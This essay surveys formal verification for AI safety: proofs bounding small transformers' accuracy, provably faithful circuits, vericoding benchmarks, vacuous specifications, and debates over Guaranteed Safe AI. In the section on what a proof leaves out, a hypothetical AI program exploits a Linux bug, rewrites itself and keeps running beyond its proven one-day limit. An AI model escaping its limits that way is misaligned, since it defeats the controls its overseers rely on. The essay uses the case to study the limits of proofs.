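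Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward network. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, so the explanation may fail when all four numbers are that small, which happens in only about 0.01% of inputs.

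Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. Each strategy calculates a number from a model's weights and includes a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. A much shorter one uses the fact that an attention head takes a weighted average. If the model gives the right answer for a few simpler inputs, such as 5, 5, 40, 9 and 12, 12, 40, 9, it must also give the right answer for 5, 12, 40, 9, so the proof only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs work with two numbers at a time, and they need the whole explanation.

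| What the proof examines | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Errors per million it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% | 800 |
| Up to three different numbers at a time | about 34 million | 95.3% | 47,000 |
| Two numbers at a time | about 2 million | 70.2% | 298,000 |
| Two at a time, with cruder worst cases | about 2 million | 34.9% | 651,000 |

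Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they combine worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose two parts of the model both affect the correct answer's lead over a wrong one, and both depend on the same input number. For one value of that number they contribute 5 and −2, and for another they contribute −1 and 3. The lead is 3 or 2, so the model is right both times. A proof that takes the worst value of each part separately gives a lead of −1 − 2 = −3, so it cannot show that the model is right. The third proof in the table avoids some of this weakening by keeping together the terms that vary with the same number.

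Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was usually tighter when the explanation fitted the model better. The size of the guarantee can therefore be used to score an explanation, and this score covers every input instead of a sample.

The main obstacle was leftover noise. A product of several matrices determines how much attention each number gets, and the pattern "larger numbers get more" is about 600 times as strong in this product as the next strongest pattern. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. This made their limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy guarantee became too weak to be useful. For example, a hundred errors of size 1 can add up to 100, but if their signs are random they usually add up to about 10. A proof has to allow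 for 100 unless it shows that the errors cancel.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small across a network's layers. If so, the difficulty will grow with depth, and their models had only one layer. They suggest settling for arguments about the typical case, which would not prove a guaranteed minimum.

### Circuits that provably match the network

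*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* provides a different kind of guarantee. It looks for a circuit, or part of a network, whose output provably stays close to the full network's. The method starts with the whole network and tries deleting one component at a time. It keeps a deletion only if a verification program proves that, for every permitted input, the remaining circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's.

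The permitted inputs lie in small regions around sample images. For handwritten digits, each circuit covers three images of the same digit and every image whose pixels are all within 0.01 of those in one of the three, on the network's input scale. The main guarantee limits how much the circuit's score for the correct class can differ from the network's, and for digits the limit is 2. This alone does not ensure that the circuit and the network choose the same class.

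The table compares these circuits with ones that a search found by testing only the sample images.

| Task | Components in the network | Components in the sampled circuit | Components in the proven circuit | Sampled circuits that held across the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
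| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

Most circuits found by sampling failed on some inputs close to the images used to find them, which is strong evidence against trusting a circuit just because it matched a few examples. Adding one to three components on average was enough to guarantee that a circuit would not fail near those images. The proofs took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit, whereas sampling took less than a second.

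The guarantee requires larger circuits as the region grows. When the permitted change per pixel rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average circuit for digits grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. A circuit that large explains very little, and even the smaller ones are still networks rather than rules, so someone has to work out what their parts do.

Deleting one component at a time can also miss a smaller circuit. If a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, deleting either ReLU term alone changes the output, but deleting both does not. The paper identifies conditions under which the search cannot stop too early in this way.

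### Code written to a specification

Researchers can replace a network without examining its internals. In vericoding, a person supplies a formal specification, and a language model writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. A proof checker then accepts or rejects the proof.

The success rates of 27%, 44% and 82% that Tegmark presents in the talk come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three systems, Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, find many steps of a proof automatically. In Lean, a language for both programs and mathematics, whoever writes the proof usually has to supply more of the steps. Models had five attempts on most tasks and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

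One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of bits. The specification defines the value of a list and requires the output to be a valid list whose value is the sum of the two inputs' values. It does not include carrying, so the model has to come up with a method.

| System | Tasks solved by at least one of nine models | Tasks solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
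| Rust with Verus | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

The well-known figures are in the middle column, so they overstate what any one model could do in 2025, and they are now out of date. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model solved 24.6% with the original procedure. When it could reason before answering, build on its earlier attempts and search Lean's library, it solved 60.3% within ten calls and 95.0% within 50. The 423 tasks exclude the two groups that had been hardest in Lean, but much of the earlier failure evidently came from the procedure rather than the model.

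Proving existing code correct has advanced further. VeriContest is a set of programming-contest problems in Rust, each with a specification and a correct solution. At its release in May 2026, the best model proved 14% of the solutions correct on its first attempt. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had translated the code and specifications into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the solutions to all 1,007 problems correct (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). The run took about 35 hours, and the median proof cost $1.20. Serbanuta and colleagues work for the company that makes the verifier, but Lean checked every proof. Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model run at its lowest effort setting, also proved the 50 theorems that had taken Opus longest.

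Whole software projects were still harder in August 2026. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 43 projects, most of them translated from widely used Python libraries. The best agent wrote and fully verified 27, and no agent succeeded on ten of the projects. Agents tended to prove each requirement separately when the proofs needed shared intermediate results. They also rewrote code in ways that broke proofs elsewhere in the project.

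None of these results involves translating weights. A verified program that adds by carrying digits would not show how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. Vericoding is also limited to what a model can write as a program. A language model can write code for addition, but if asked for a pedestrian detector, it will probably write code that trains or runs another neural network. The knowledge that is hardest to extract from weights may therefore also be hard to obtain through vericoding.

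### Has the difficulty moved to the specification?

According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), the usual verification methods check a program against its specification but offer little help in judging whether the specification captures what people meant.

The vericoding benchmark illustrates the risk. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Those programs met their specifications, but the specifications differed from what the benchmark's makers had intended.

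*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification only requires the result to be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, and a checker will accept the proof that it does, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

Vempaty and colleagues also repeated an earlier method for generating verified Dafny code, using Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those contained no statement of what the result should be, so Dafny had checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish. The examples in the prompt also lacked such statements. Vempaty and colleagues attribute the problem to how people report success rather than to the method.

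Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs in one set of Rust tasks and 14.8% in another still failed hidden tests. They caution that a failed test does not prove that the specification was at fault. But if the tests and the software tools are sound, and a program proven to meet its specification fails a test, the specification must allow the wrong answer.

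On its first attempt at VeriContest, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a description for 92% of problems and a correct specification for 48%, but proved only 14% of the existing solutions correct. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that an older model, o3, also did better at specifications than at proofs on a different benchmark, getting 52.3% of specifications right but only 4.9% of proofs. With the later Claude Opus 5.5, proof is no longer an obstacle on VeriContest. Nobody has published a comparable score for its specifications, so it may write correct ones more often than GPT-5.5 did.

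AI can also help find bad specifications. In Vero, an agent that suspects an error may prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, or that the official solution violates it. These proofs exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. Requirements that are too weak are harder to catch than impossible ones, because they contradict nothing and someone has to notice that they allow an unwanted result. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) therefore argues that reviewing and testing specifications matters more than ever now that AI generates the proofs.

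### Who can specify a pedestrian?

People agree on the right answers to contest problems, but a complete specification for a pedestrian detector would itself amount to a perfect detector. *CAMUS* (2019) proposes using a simulator to get around this. The pedestrian's position in a simulated street is known because it is one of the simulator's settings. This allows an exact requirement: for every permitted setting, the detector must find the pedestrian in the resulting image. But a proof of this covers only streets and people as the simulator draws them.

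*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second trained network as part of the specification. To check that a network driving a car slows down for stop signs, the verifier trains a separate network to recognise the signs, then tries to prove that the car slows down whenever this second network detects one. If neither network recognises a stop sign covered in snow, the proof can succeed even though the car does not slow down for that sign. The paper therefore recommends training the second network on different data, so that the two do not share systematic errors.

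One can also verify all of a system except its perception network. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) replaces the network with a table of how often it makes each kind of error, measured separately for different conditions. A verifier then calculates a limit on the probability that the whole system fails. Analysing the whole system is useful because a controller may recover from an occasional wrong reading but not from several in a row. The paper applies the method to a system that guides aircraft along taxiways and to a simulated racing car. The accuracy of the result depends on the images used to measure the error rates.

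Each of these methods makes a proof possible by replacing the real pedestrian or sign with a precisely defined substitute. Experiments are still needed to test whether the substitute is close enough to the real thing.

### What a proof leaves out

*Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* (Mayer, 2023) raises the same problem for the whole plan to extract verified code from powerful AI. Specifications are easy to write for chess or a theorem prover, where the entire environment is a set of rules, but extremely difficult to write when they have to refer to the real world. To formally require that a system not kill humans, someone must first define a human in terms that the system's model of the world contains.

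Mayer also argues that a correct proof can fail to protect anyone. Suppose people prove that an AI program always stops within a day, which they believe is too short for it to do serious harm. The program then exploits a bug in Linux, rewrites itself and keeps running. The theorem about the original program is still true, but it assumes that the computer does only what that program's instructions specify. More generally, the system can go wrong wherever the proof does not model it in detail.

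Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar objection to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The paper proposes combining a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the AI safe according to both. Hatfield-Dodds argues that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong.

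Defenders of provable safety accept much of this. Omohundro agrees that safety is a property of whole systems and that a weakness at one level can spread to others. Omohundro proposes modelling every relevant level, from software and operating systems to chips, and proving that each one meets the overall safety requirements. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, would publish certificates that a machine can check. This answers the Linux example well, because people designed the operating system and can say exactly what it should do, but it is a weaker answer for pedestrians or human behaviour, which nobody designed.

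Another defender, Martinez Suñe, rejects the idea that the approach promises a failure rate of zero. A specification can instead require that the chance of a certain harm stay below a limit, such as one in a million. This goal is more realistic, but the proof only covers the probability within the model. If the model assumes that a sensor fails once in a billion hours and it really fails once in a thousand hours, the theorem still holds, but the real risk may be far above the limit.

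Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people should be extremely sceptical of claims that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major threats from AI. Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion, arguing that AI will bring much more powerful adversaries as well as better mathematical tools. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers most of the proposals immature but thinks AI could do real good by making ordinary software more secure. Tegmark's group has started work of this kind by verifying the messaging app Signal. Verification suits a messaging app much better than a pedestrian detector because the app's designers can say who should be able to read a message.
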